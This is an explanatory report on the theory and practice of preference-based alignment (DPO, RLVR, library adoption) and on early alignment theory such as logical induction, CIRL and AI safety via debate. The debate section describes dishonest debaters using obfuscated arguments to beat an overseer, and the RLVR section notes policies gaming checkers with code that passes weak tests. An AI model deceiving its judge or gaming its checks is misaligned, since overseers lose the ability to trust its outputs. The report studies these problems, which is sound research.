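A response can have high average utility and still be bad for some people. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first. One comparison per person can't support that choice, because an even split could mean either that everyone is indifferent or that two halves of the group strongly disagree. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell these cases apart.

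The average also depends on the common scale chosen for different people's utilities, which comparisons alone don't determine. It excludes people who never rate answers, even if the answers affect them.

Researchers have proposed several ways to protect minorities. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that alignment with a single reward is impossible when preferences are diverse. They instead learn a reward model for each group and maximize the reward of the worst-off group. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proposes a policy that reflects each group's preferences in proportion to its size. These goals can conflict, since a very small group could determine the MaxMin policy but would have little influence on the proportional one.

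Nash learning's guarantee applies to the population as a whole, not to each group within it. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give a method that achieves the same bound for every group on a list, even if the groups overlap, by letting the policy depend on which groups a user belongs to. In an experiment with human ratings of four coffees and one simulated comparison per person, the worst-off group's distortion was 1.08 with this method and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning. Both figures are far below the worst-case bounds at κ = 5. The developer must choose the groups in advance and know who belongs to them. Reaching the same accuracy for a group that makes up 1% of users also takes about 100 times as many comparisons in total as reaching it for the whole population.

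Rights are harder to fit into any method that only combines preferences. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen to RLHF. Suppose a chatbot could tell crude jokes to Ann, to Ben or to neither. Ann would most like neither to hear them, then herself, then Ben. Ben would most like Ann to hear them, then himself, then neither. If each person decides what they themselves hear, "neither" beats "Ann", because Ann doesn't want the jokes, and "Ben" beats "neither", because Ben does. Yet both prefer "Ann" to "Ben", so every option loses to another. Sen proved that no rule can work for all possible preferences, respect unanimous preferences and also give at least two people a say over their own affairs. To protect such rights, a developer has to restrict when the group's preferences count, and comparisons of answers don't show what those restrictions should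 be.

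## Which algorithms from this theory are used in practice?

DPO, often with an added supervised loss, is the only algorithm from this literature that has become standard. Most of the methods with stronger guarantees got no further than a software library or a test by another research group, and χPO seems only to have been cited. The strongest evidence that a method is used in practice is a developer naming it in the training report of a released model. Library support and outside tests are weaker evidence, since a widely used library may include a method that few people run, and outside researchers may test one that nobody deploys.

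### Released models

Rafailov and colleagues published DPO in May 2023. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that many groups were then struggling to reproduce RLHF, and that most open "aligned" models had only supervised fine-tuning. It took until about the autumn to find data and settings that worked for DPO, in particular what Lambert calls "surprisingly low learning rates". Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, two open chat models that Lambert helped build, came out that October and November, and DPO spread quickly afterwards.

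*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) reports that by 2024 open developers had settled on supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers. The developers' own reports show that their use of DPO departs from the theory.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training, each with new preference data and a DPO stage. Meta tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and did better on instruction following. Meta added a supervised loss on the preferred responses, with a weight of 0.2, partly to stop their probability from falling.

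Tülu 3 (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, used a version of DPO that divides each response's log-ratio, log(π/π_ref), by the response's length. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* traces this change to an ablation in the paper on SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model. Suppose the preferred response has 400 tokens and a log-ratio of 8, and the other has 100 tokens and a log-ratio of 4. DPO's margin is 8 − 4 = 4, so it treats the pair as correctly ordered. The length-normalized margin is 0.02 − 0.04 = −0.02, so the new loss treats the pair as wrongly ordered. Dividing by length weakens the incentive to write long answers, but the loss no longer corresponds to the KL-penalized objective from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO.

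The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes DPO on about 150,000 pairs of responses. In each pair, the preferred response had passed quality checks, such as running code or matching a known answer, and the other had failed them. For *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute took preferred responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. No rater compared the two responses, and neither came from the model being trained. Most of the guarantees, however, assume that humans chose between responses drawn from π_ref.

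None of these four recipes uses IPO, XPO, χPO, Nash-MD or an explicit pessimistic reward estimate.

### The TRL library

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, maintains TRL, a library for training language models after pretraining. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) reports 3 million downloads a month and more than 75 methods. The library has a stable part, whose interface changes only under fixed rules, and an experimental part, whose interface can change without following them. A method moves to the stable part if enough people use it to justify the work of maintaining it, so its inclusion there is weak evidence of demand.

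DPO and reward modelling are in the stable part of Hugging Face's *TRL* library. Its trainer list marks Nash-MD, XPO, online DPO and PPO (which was used to train InstructGPT) as experimental, but Hugging Face has not removed any of them. KTO, which learns from separate "good" and "bad" labels instead of pairs, was a candidate for promotion in March 2026, and Hugging Face now documents it outside the experimental part.

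Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* lists 15 losses for the stable DPO trainer, including IPO, SPPO (a self-play loss), and a supervised loss that can be added to DPO. χPO is not on the list. Users can replace the KL divergence with any of three named alternatives, but χ² is not one of them. χPO would need only a few extra lines of code in such a trainer, so its absence is more likely due to lack of interest than to technical difficulty.

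Having a method in the library does not mean having the method that the theorem describes:

- In the example that Hugging Face gives for Nash-MD, the trainer receives an ordinary reward model with one score per response, which rules out the cycles that the method was designed for.
- SPPO approximates an equilibrium by using estimated win rates. The library's version counts the winner of each pair as winning with probability 1, as Hugging Face notes, and it can run on a fixed dataset with no self-play at all.
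- For IPO, the suggested settings include a learning rate of 0.01, which is 10,000 times the DPO trainer's default. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues used it in their experiment with three possible responses, and nobody should expect it to work for a language model.
- XPO keeps its exploration term, with a default weight of 0.00001. Hugging Face's *XPO Trainer* demonstrates it on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, with a reward model in place of raters.

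Other libraries offer less. Hugging Face compared nine of them in March 2026. Five offered ready-made preference training, and all five included DPO. Only TRL and OAT, a research library, had XPO or IPO. OAT had 218 downloads a month from the main Python package index. Download counts are a crude measure of use because automated systems account for many of them, but that probably doesn't explain a gap between 218 and 3 million.

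### Independent comparisons

Comparisons by outside researchers give little reason to switch from DPO to its theoretically motivated successors. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) tuned and tested many preference losses on the same data. With the base version of Llama 3 8B, DPO had a length-controlled score of 18.2 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 14.4 for IPO, but IPO led on Arena-Hard by 17.8 to 15.9. SimPO scored 22.0 and 23.4 on the two benchmarks, but it was the paper's own method. IPO's protection against infinite margins therefore brought no consistent advantage. Developers usually stop DPO training long before the margins get extreme, which may be why.

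The best outside evidence on XPO comes from Chen and colleagues' experiment with SE-POPO, in which XPO's win rate was only 0.6 points higher than repeated DPO's. That difference is too small to justify another hyperparameter, but the experiment also provides little evidence about the rare responses for which XPO was designed.

The choice between DPO and PPO has had much more attention. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that PPO outperformed DPO by up to 2.5 points in mathematics and 1.2 points in general domains. They also found that better preference data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8 points. A developer with a limited budget would probably gain more from improving the data than from changing the algorithm.

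Explicit pessimism has been tested only indirectly. The algorithm of Zhu and colleagues needs a confidence set, which nobody knows how to compute reliably for a large network. A practical substitute is to train several reward models and distrust responses on which they disagree. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) tested such ensembles and found that they reduce the exploitation of reward errors but don't eliminate it, because the models tend to share mistakes. When they do, their disagreement understates the true uncertainty. TRL adopted a different idea from that paper, a small penalty that keeps rewards centred on zero. This fixes the overall reward level, which comparisons leave undetermined.

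The table gives the furthest that each method has got in the four model families above, in TRL and in these comparisons.

| Method | Furthest adoption | Source |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Released models, including Zephyr-Beta, Tülu 2 and Llama 3 | Lambert; Meta |
| DPO with a supervised loss | Released models, including Llama 3 | Meta |
| IPO | Stable library option; tested by others | Hugging Face; Meng and colleagues |
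| XPO | Experimental trainer; tested by others | Hugging Face; Chen and colleagues |
| Nash-MD | Experimental trainer | Hugging Face |
| Self-play methods | Stable library option, for an approximation of SPPO | Hugging Face |
| Pessimistic reward estimation | Tested by others only in the form of ensembles | *Helping or Herding?* |
| χPO | Cited only; absent from the DPO trainer's options | Hugging Face |

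### What theory contributed to the methods in use

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO, a simpler training method, by rearranging a known formula. It appealed to developers because it made RLHF cheaper and easier to run, a benefit they could see immediately. They did not need to believe that DPO and RLHF reach the same optimum, and real training runs stop far from that optimum anyway.

XPO and χPO are small changes to DPO. Their inventors looked for a method whose worst case they could bound, then simplified it until it took this form. The benefits are hard for a developer to see. XPO should help when good responses are extremely rare, which the usual chat benchmarks don't measure. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, χPO helped most at values of β that a developer would have rejected after seeing the results.

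Engineers were already using the KL penalty to train language models on human preferences in 2019, before theorems established what it can and can't do. Huang and colleagues' proof that the penalty is too weak has not led the developers above to replace it.

The added supervised loss has a similar history. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* combined it with DPO in April 2024, a month before Liu and colleagues published their proof that it limits overoptimization. Hugging Face lists a weight of 0.005 for the theoretical paper and 1 for the earlier one, though the two may scale the loss differently, so the true gap could be smaller than 200-fold. Meta credited the earlier, empirical paper for its own version. Developers would probably use this loss today even if nobody had proved anything about it.

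There is a stronger case that theory mattered indirectly. Results on coverage explain why new responses from the current policy are worth collecting, and modern recipes do run many rounds of generation and feedback. But Anthropic was already collecting new comparisons every week in 2022, before most of these results existed, so it is hard to credit the theorems for this practice.

### Full rankings or pairs

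Zhu and colleagues recommended using the likelihood of a whole ranking in their January paper, and Zhu's own group later did so for Starling-7B, an open chat model it released in November 2023. The group trained the reward model with this likelihood on GPT-4's rankings of seven responses to each prompt.

This did not become the norm. The DPO trainer in TRL expects one preferred and one rejected response per example. Hugging Face implements the simplified version of EXO for pairs, although the full version uses more than two responses. The potential gain was small, and a developer who collects only pairs loses nothing by ignoring the advice.

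For Llama 2, Meta collected extra information by having raters also mark how much better the preferred answer was, on a four-point scale. It then trained the reward model to separate the two answers' scores by a margin that depended on this rating. In one setting that Hugging Face reproduces, the margin is 1 for "significantly better" and 1/3 for "slightly better". Comparisons alone provide very little information about large reward gaps, and the margin addresses this weakness. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less as the amount of data grew.

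### Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards

The larger change since 2024 is that much of the training no longer uses comparisons. One alternative is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which suits tasks such as mathematics and programming. The term comes from the Tülu 3 report, according to Lambert (2026) in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*.

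A common algorithm for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to one question, the program gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries has only a 1.6% chance of producing a correct answer in a group of 16. RLVR removes the noise in human choices but still has the exploration problem that Xie and colleagues studied.

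An exact checker also weakens the case for the KL penalty, because it has far fewer errors to exploit than a learned reward. Hugging Face lists a penalty weight (β) of 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, and zero for three later methods, DAPO, Dr. GRPO and GSPO. It lists 0.03 for an earlier method that learns from human feedback. Policies can still exploit checkers, for example with code that passes weak tests, and Hugging Face plans automatic warnings for policies that over-optimize the checker.

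Preference algorithms are also used to learn from answers that have been checked for correctness. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* builds its preference pairs from correct and incorrect solutions, as Qwen2.5 did for part of its data. The correct solution is then always preferred, so the DPO loss places no limit on the margin. The supervised loss is especially useful here because it keeps the probability of the correct solution high.

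*Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI divide their combined computing power. Between early 2024 and late 2026, the share for pretraining fell from 67% to 7%, while the share for reinforcement learning and other later training rose from 5% to 55%. The estimates don't separate RLHF from RLVR, but task lengths suggest that most of the increase went to RLVR. In a day of training at Microsoft AI, the median attempt took 2 minutes for instruction following and 93 minutes for software engineering. Even if the two had equal numbers of attempts, software engineering would take roughly 98% of their combined time.

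### What preference data still does in late 2026

Comparisons remain useful for qualities that no program can check, such as tone, helpfulness and the handling of sensitive requests. DeepSeek-R1 first went through reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and a final stage added training on human preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar last stage, in which a reward model trained on human preference data scores answers to prompts that have no reference solution.

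Lambert reports that current reinforcement learning also relies heavily on language models to grade responses on tasks without a checkable answer. A grader that follows written criteria may need no new human comparisons, although its earlier training probably included some. The guarantees in this literature would then apply to the grader's choices, but they wouldn't ensure that people agree with those choices.

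In some 2026 recipes, developers train a separate specialist model for each domain and then merge the specialists into one model, which learns to match their token probabilities on answers it writes itself. Lambert names MiMo-V2-Flash, DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra as examples. One specialist may have learned from preference comparisons with DPO or RLHF, but the merging step uses no comparisons. No theorem above covers that step, so a guarantee for the specialist does not automatically carry over to the final model.

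### What closed laboratories do not disclose

In 2022, OpenAI published the number of prompts, the size of the reward model and the best values of β for InstructGPT. A year later, its technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the training method or how the dataset was built. Public knowledge of closed models has since come mostly from brief summaries and outside estimates. For example, Lambert and Timbers describe the closed recipes of 2024 as having many stages of RLHF, and Lambert believes that the latest GPT models also merge specialists.

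Outsiders generally don't know the details needed to apply the theory, such as how many comparisons a laboratory collects, what share comes from people, which responses the raters see, and how strongly training penalizes distance from π_ref. They also can't tell which algorithm a laboratory trains with on those comparisons. A closed laboratory could be using χPO or an explicit pessimistic reward, so the low adoption in the table is firmly established only for open models and public software.

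## Which formal alignment problems had most theorists left alone before 2022?

Before 2022, few learning theorists worked on four formal problems in alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Between 2016 and 2020, a few researchers asked how a machine should reason about mathematics it has no time to work out, how it can learn without making an irreversible mistake, how a person should teach it their goals, and how a weak judge can check a much stronger system. This work began as theory about systems nobody had built, whereas RLHF was in use before most of its theory existed. Reasoning about mathematics was the most neglected of the four. There were exceptions to the neglect for irreversible mistakes and for learning a person's goals, with theorems published at leading conferences.

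### Logical induction

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, called its theoretical programme "agent foundations". Its researchers wanted a principled account of how an ideal agent would reason and decide, including how it should reason about copies of itself or successors with more computing power. Their best-known result is in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016).

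Suppose we know a program's code but have no time to run it. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow us to be uncertain about its output. If the output is in fact 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is 7, and the laws of probability require us to be at least as sure of the output as we are that 1 + 1 = 2.

Garrabrant and colleagues replaced those laws with a condition about betting. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the reasoner's probability is the price of that share. Roughly, no polynomial-time trading strategy may earn unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. Suppose the price of "the nth digit of π is 7" stayed near 20 cents for large n. A trader could keep selling these shares and would pay out on about a tenth of them, earning an average of 10 cents per share. The price must therefore approach 10 cents, unless there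 is a fast way to predict the digits.

The main result is an algorithm that satisfies this condition. It simulates a growing number of traders, each with a limited budget, and sets each day's prices so that the traders together can gain almost nothing. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that its probabilities become logically consistent in the limit and that it learns many patterns long before it can prove them. But they call the algorithm "ultimately impractical", and the guarantees hold only eventually, with poor bounds on how long that takes.

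A short version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), appeared at TARK, a conference on rationality and knowledge that draws logicians, economists and computer scientists.

### Learning when a mistake can be final

In a 2018 post on the AI Alignment Forum, Vanessa Kosoy, whose work MIRI supported, proposed a "learning-theoretic agenda" for expressing alignment problems in the language of learning theory. The clearest example is the problem of traps, which she presented in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy 2019) at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR.

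Suppose an agent has two buttons. One gives a reward of 1 every round, and the other leads to a trap, a state where the reward is 0 forever. An agent that doesn't know which is which can't find out without risking the trap, so every algorithm has regret proportional to time for at least one of the two possible arrangements of the buttons. Earlier regret bounds either assumed that there were no traps or used a definition of regret that doesn't count falling into one as a lasting loss.

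Kosoy's agent can instead hand a decision to an advisor. The advisor must never enter a trap, and in every situation must have at least some small probability p of choosing the best action. It can otherwise be quite bad at the task, so an agent that always asked would be safe but might earn very little. The algorithm works as follows:

1. The agent keeps a list of hypotheses, each of which describes both how the world works and how the advisor behaves. It discards any hypothesis whose probability becomes too low.
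2. At regular intervals, it draws one hypothesis at random according to the current probabilities and plans the best actions under it.
3. Before acting, it checks whether the advisor might take the planned action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action can't be a trap under any of them, and the agent takes it. Otherwise it asks the advisor and learns from what the advisor does.

If the agent's horizon is roughly T rounds, its total regret is of order T^(3/4) and it asks for help on the order of T^(1/4) times. When T grows 10,000-fold, the agent makes only ten times as many requests for help in total, and its average regret per round falls to a tenth.

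The constants are far less encouraging. With ten hypotheses, two actions, p = 0.1 and ordinary mistakes that each lose about nine rounds' worth of reward, the bound on the average loss drops below 0.1 only when T is about 3 trillion, if we set the theorem's unspecified constant to 1. The theorem also requires the true world to be among the agent's hypotheses, and it covers only finitely many hypotheses, states and actions. It proves that safe learning is possible in principle, and Kosoy knew of no earlier regret bound for an agent that asks for help.

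### Teaching a robot what one wants

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function by watching them act, and usually assumes that they act as well as possible. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that this assumption is wrong when the person knows that a robot is learning from them. In their model, CIRL, a person and a robot play a game in which both receive the person's reward but only the person knows what it is. This gives the person a reason to teach the robot and the robot a reason to learn.

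Their example involves paperclips, each worth θ to the person, and staples, each worth 1 − θ. The robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The person first makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ = 0.49 and the robot assumes that the person maximizes their own immediate reward.

| The person makes | Immediate reward | Robot's estimate of θ | The robot makes | Reward from the robot's items |
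|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 0.25 | 90 staples | 45.9 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50 of each | 50.0 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that expert demonstrations are not always the best way to teach a robot what a person wants. In their example, a person who slightly prefers staples to paperclips makes a few office supplies while a robot watches, and the robot then makes many more. The expert choice is to make two staples, but this suggests a strong preference that the person doesn't have. If the person makes one of each instead, they give up 0.02 in reward now and gain 4.1 later, because the robot learns their preference more accurately. In simulated navigation tasks with 500 randomly drawn reward functions, a robot also learned better from demonstrations designed to teach than from expert ones.

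Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that finding the best pair of strategies for the person and the robot reduces to a planning problem for a single decision-maker, in which the number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible reward functions. This is exponentially easier than the general problem of cooperating with private information, though still hard. The reduction assumes that the person and robot can agree on their strategies beforehand, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede is unrealistic. It also gives no bound on how many demonstrations the robot needs, which learning theorists would normally ask for.

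Other researchers knew of CIRL. It appeared at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, and a 2018 survey, *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes it in some detail. But much of the direct follow-up came from the same Berkeley group. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) added models of how people teach and interpret one another. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) solved larger games but described real-world value alignment as still far off.

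### Debate as a way to check a stronger system

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) took its formal problem from complexity theory. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who couldn't work out the answer alone decides who won. The paper's theorem replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm.

A polynomial-time judge can answer the questions in the class P without help. If one system gives it a proof to check, it can answer those in NP. With two debaters who play optimally for polynomially many rounds, it can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

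The extra power comes from narrowing a dispute until the judge can check it. Suppose, for example, that one debater claims a program gives a certain output after about a million steps, and the other disagrees. The first debater states what the computer's memory holds halfway through. The second says which half contains an error, and they repeat the process on that half. After 20 rounds, a single step is left, which the judge can check. A false claim about the whole computation requires a false claim about at least one step, so an honest opponent can always expose it.

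In the original debate scheme, the honest debater has to know what is in memory at every stage, which may mean running the whole computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) identifies this as a flaw, because the honest side might need an exponential number of steps. In its protocols, the honest side needs only polynomially many steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. Barnes and Christiano had found another problem in 2020, which they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can build an argument so long and complicated that the honest one has no short rebuttal. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras returned to that problem in 2025.

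The original debate paper circulated as a preprint, and several others worked on the idea early on. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), for example, modeled when debate rewards honesty. Irving also co-wrote the main improvements to the complexity theory, so they are only partly evidence of outside interest. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) continues the theoretical work. Experimenters have probably been more active than theorists. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reviews earlier trials, which had mixed results on whether debate helps human judges, and reports that judge accuracy improved with its own trained debaters.

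### Two theorems that count against neglect

Kareem Amin of Google Research and Nan Jiang and Satinder Singh of the University of Michigan worked outside the AI safety community on learning human goals. In their 2017 NeurIPS paper, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they cite AI safety articles on misspecified rewards as a motive and say that those articles mostly discuss broad concerns, whereas their own paper offers mathematics.

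In their model, an agent works for the same person on many tasks. Each task has a known reward, such as points for parking a car. The person adds a hidden reward that is the same in every task, such as one for courtesy to other drivers. The agent proposes a policy. If the policy falls short of the best one by more than ε, the person counts this as a mistake and demonstrates the best policy.

If the agent can choose the tasks, it can find the hidden reward of every state to within ε after about log(1/ε) demonstrations. In each task, the person can stay in a state and collect its hidden reward plus a known amount, or leave for a state worth zero. Their choice shows whether that sum is above zero, so the agent can adjust the known amount and halve the range of possible values each time. About ten demonstrations give an accuracy of 0.001, however many states there are, because each demonstration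 covers all of them. The known rewards provide a scale, which was missing from the noiseless example that Wang and colleagues gave for comparisons, where no amount of data could reveal the size of a reward gap.

In the second theorem, an adversary chooses the tasks. With d features, the agent makes at most on the order of d²·log(d/ε) mistakes, however many tasks it faces. It keeps an ellipsoid that contains all the rewards consistent with past demonstrations and acts on the reward at the centre. Each mistake rules out at least half of the ellipsoid, and the agent draws a smaller one around the rest. For ten features and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 460 mistakes, ignoring constants. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020), on how to test whether a robot's values match a person's, cites both this paper and CIRL, so people working on reward learning knew of the result, though the citation doesn't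 show that theorists extended it.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, Conference on Learning Theory, 2020) addressed irreversible mistakes. It aims for an agent that avoids disasters its designers can't describe in advance. The agent collects models of the world, starting with the most probable, until they cover a fixed share of its belief, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy that does best under the worst of these models. It defers to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to earn noticeably more or when every option has a worst-case value of zero.

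Their main safety theorem is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause a given kind of event. The proof uses an imaginary model that agrees with the true world until the event happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Before the event, no observation can make this model less likely relative to the truth. As long as the agent still considers this model, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

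If the agent's initial belief gives the imaginary model a weight w, and the models it considers always cover a share s of its belief, the chance that it breaks precedent is at most (1 − s)/w. If w is one in a million, lowering this bound to 1% requires s = 99.999999%. The theorem treats good and bad novelties alike, but the agent doesn't simply copy its mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the limit it earns at least as much reward as the mentor and its probability of asking for help approaches zero. They give no finite-time bound on performance, and the agent takes too much computation to run except with very simple classes of models.

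Cohen and Hutter's paper is a weaker exception to the claim that theorists neglected these problems than Amin, Jiang and Singh's, because Cohen worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied risks from advanced AI and helped fund his paper. Still, COLT's reviewers accepted Cohen and Hutter's theorem, which had an explicit safety motive, two years before ChatGPT, so the field was not closed to such work.

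### Who continued the work on irreversible mistakes

Cohen and Hutter cite Kosoy's regret bound, and so does *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), from the same group. Wider interest came later, though *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) says that nearly all of learning theory still assumes no single mistake does too much harm. It proves that if a learner could master the mentor's behaviour in a world without catastrophes, it can also learn in a world with them, while its regret and its rate of asking for help both approach zero.

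Kosoy moved closer to mainstream learning theory. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) grew out of a master's degree at the Hebrew University under Shai Shalev-Shwartz, a prominent learning theorist. An ordinary bandit hypothesis assigns each action one probability distribution over outcomes. In Kosoy's version, a hypothesis assigns each action a set of possible distributions, and an adversary may choose among them. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), by Appel and Kosoy, extends the approach to a broader class of decision problems and appeared at COLT. In *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025), Kosoy thanks another learning theorist, Shay Moran, for suggesting approaches.

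*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) cites Kosoy's agenda posts from 2018 and 2023, so technical work still draws on the agenda. But MIRI and other AI safety funders paid for much of this research, and Kosoy and a few collaborators wrote most of it. Learning theorists have advised on the agenda and accepted its results more than they have adopted it.

### How outsiders judged agent foundations

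The best evidence of how academics saw MIRI's work comes from 2016, when Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, was considering a grant. It asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own advisers to assess recent MIRI results. Its *Anonymized Reviews* (2016) cover three of the papers.

Although some reviews were negative, the outside reviewer of a paper on theorem provers that reason about themselves called it an important milestone and guessed that about 20 people in the world could have started such a project straight away.

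A forerunner of logical induction did worse in review. One reviewer pointed out that its algorithm takes doubly exponential time, and that a user who stops it early cannot tell how close the current probability is to the final one. The same reviewer was enthusiastic about the general area but thought MIRI's researchers lacked "computer science sensibilities".

The harshest comments concerned a paper on forecasting with ever longer delays before the answers arrive, a standard kind of problem in learning theory. One reviewer thought that a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. Another found gaps in a central proof and asked why MIRI hadn't tried the simplest standard algorithm. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) replied for MIRI that this algorithm fails on an example in the paper. He accepted that the proof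 was loose, and a colleague posted corrections.

Open Philanthropy concluded that progress had been slow. It compared all the work it reviewed to what a bright doctoral student might do in one to three years without a supervisor. It gave MIRI $500,000, a third of the annual amount it had considered.

These reviews say little about logical induction itself, because MIRI had not yet written it up. In 2017 Open Philanthropy made a larger grant, partly because an outside machine-learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very favourably. The sample also left out the one paper that MIRI had written mainly for academic readers, as a MIRI employee noted in a forum thread, *Is the logical induction result going to be published/presented at a conference?*

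### Why so few theorists joined

Soares says MIRI chose these problems because they suited existing fields badly. He expected established researchers to handle questions that fit their methods, so MIRI could add more by looking for "low-hanging fruit on strange branches". On this view, the problems needed new mathematics because the existing tools left out what mattered. For example, probability theory can't represent uncertainty about the result of a known computation. Kosoy makes a similar but narrower case for new regret bounds, keeping the standard framework and dropping only the assumption that mistakes are recoverable.

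Soares did not claim that the individual results were hard, and he agreed that the delay paper was a small advance. He said it was valuable because it conflicted with the forerunner of logical induction. Simple methods for respecting logical relationships did not work together with simple methods for learning statistical patterns, and the attempt to combine them led to logical induction. His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, in comments that Soares reproduced, expected useful safety techniques to have very simple cores and took difficult proofs as a sign of confusion about the subject. A theorist whose career depends on difficult proofs would have had little reason to join such a programme.

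Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, gave the critics' account in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017). He knew of no case in which a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped anyone design or repair a real one. He put the chance that MIRI's approach would be very helpful at about 10%, partly because he thought training systems to reason as people do was more promising.

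Dewey also treated the lack of strong advocates among AI researchers as evidence against the work. MIRI's position outside academia and unusual writing style could explain some of that, but he doubted they explained all of it, since researchers at Berkeley had taken up other topics that MIRI promoted, such as how to specify an AI system's values. He acknowledged as a counterexample that few professional philosophers had taken up MIRI's decision theory, though he was fairly sure it was a significant advance in philosophy.

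## Why did theorists take up this problem after ChatGPT?

Theorists probably took up RLHF because ChatGPT made the problem important and they already had most of the tools to study it. Concern about dangerous AI seems to have mattered less. These conclusions are inferences from dates, affiliations and the reasons theorists give in print, since nobody appears to have surveyed them about their choice.

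### How quickly the literature grew

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. About two months later, Zhu and colleagues posted what they called "the first step towards providing a theoretical framework for RLHF". They list five related papers from 2019 to 2022 on learning from comparisons or similar one-bit feedback, so their work was new mostly because it studied a fixed dataset like InstructGPT's. Papers on DPO and on online learning followed in May and June 2023. A year later the subject was so crowded that two other groups posted similar algorithms just before Xie and colleagues posted XPO.

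No one seems to have published a count of theory papers on RLHF. The closest substitute is *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), which counts papers on all kinds of reinforcement learning at five conferences. The number rose from about 138 in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025, and the paper suggests that RLHF and related work caused part of the rise. But the number grew every year, with no clear break after 2022, so this count is too coarse to reveal a surge in theory.

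The introduction to Xie and colleagues' paper lists ten earlier attempts to adapt exploration methods from reinforcement learning theory to RLHF. Four date from 2020 to 2022 and six from 2023 or the first five months of 2024, so the rate rose from about 1.3 papers a year to about 4. This is a rough estimate, because the sample is small and authors tend to cite recent work. But the list also leaves out most research on fixed datasets and on DPO, nearly all of which is newer than ChatGPT. By 2026 the field had become specialized, and at least five papers that year dealt with how fast a learner can improve under a KL penalty.

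Conferences also added events on the subject. ICML, a large machine-learning conference, hosted a workshop called *The Many Facets of Preference-based Learning* (2023), and NeurIPS ran a tutorial called *Do You Prefer Learning with Preferences* (2023) later that year. COLT, the main conference on learning theory, held a workshop called *Foundations of Post-training* (2025). Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. The first topic in the workshop's *Call for abstracts* (2025) was "Computational and statistical foundations of alignment". COLT held a second workshop on post-training in June 2026, listed on its *Workshop Day* (2026) page, and ICML had a session of talks on *RLHF and Post-training* that July. NeurIPS has scheduled another workshop on the theory of post-training for December 12, 2026.

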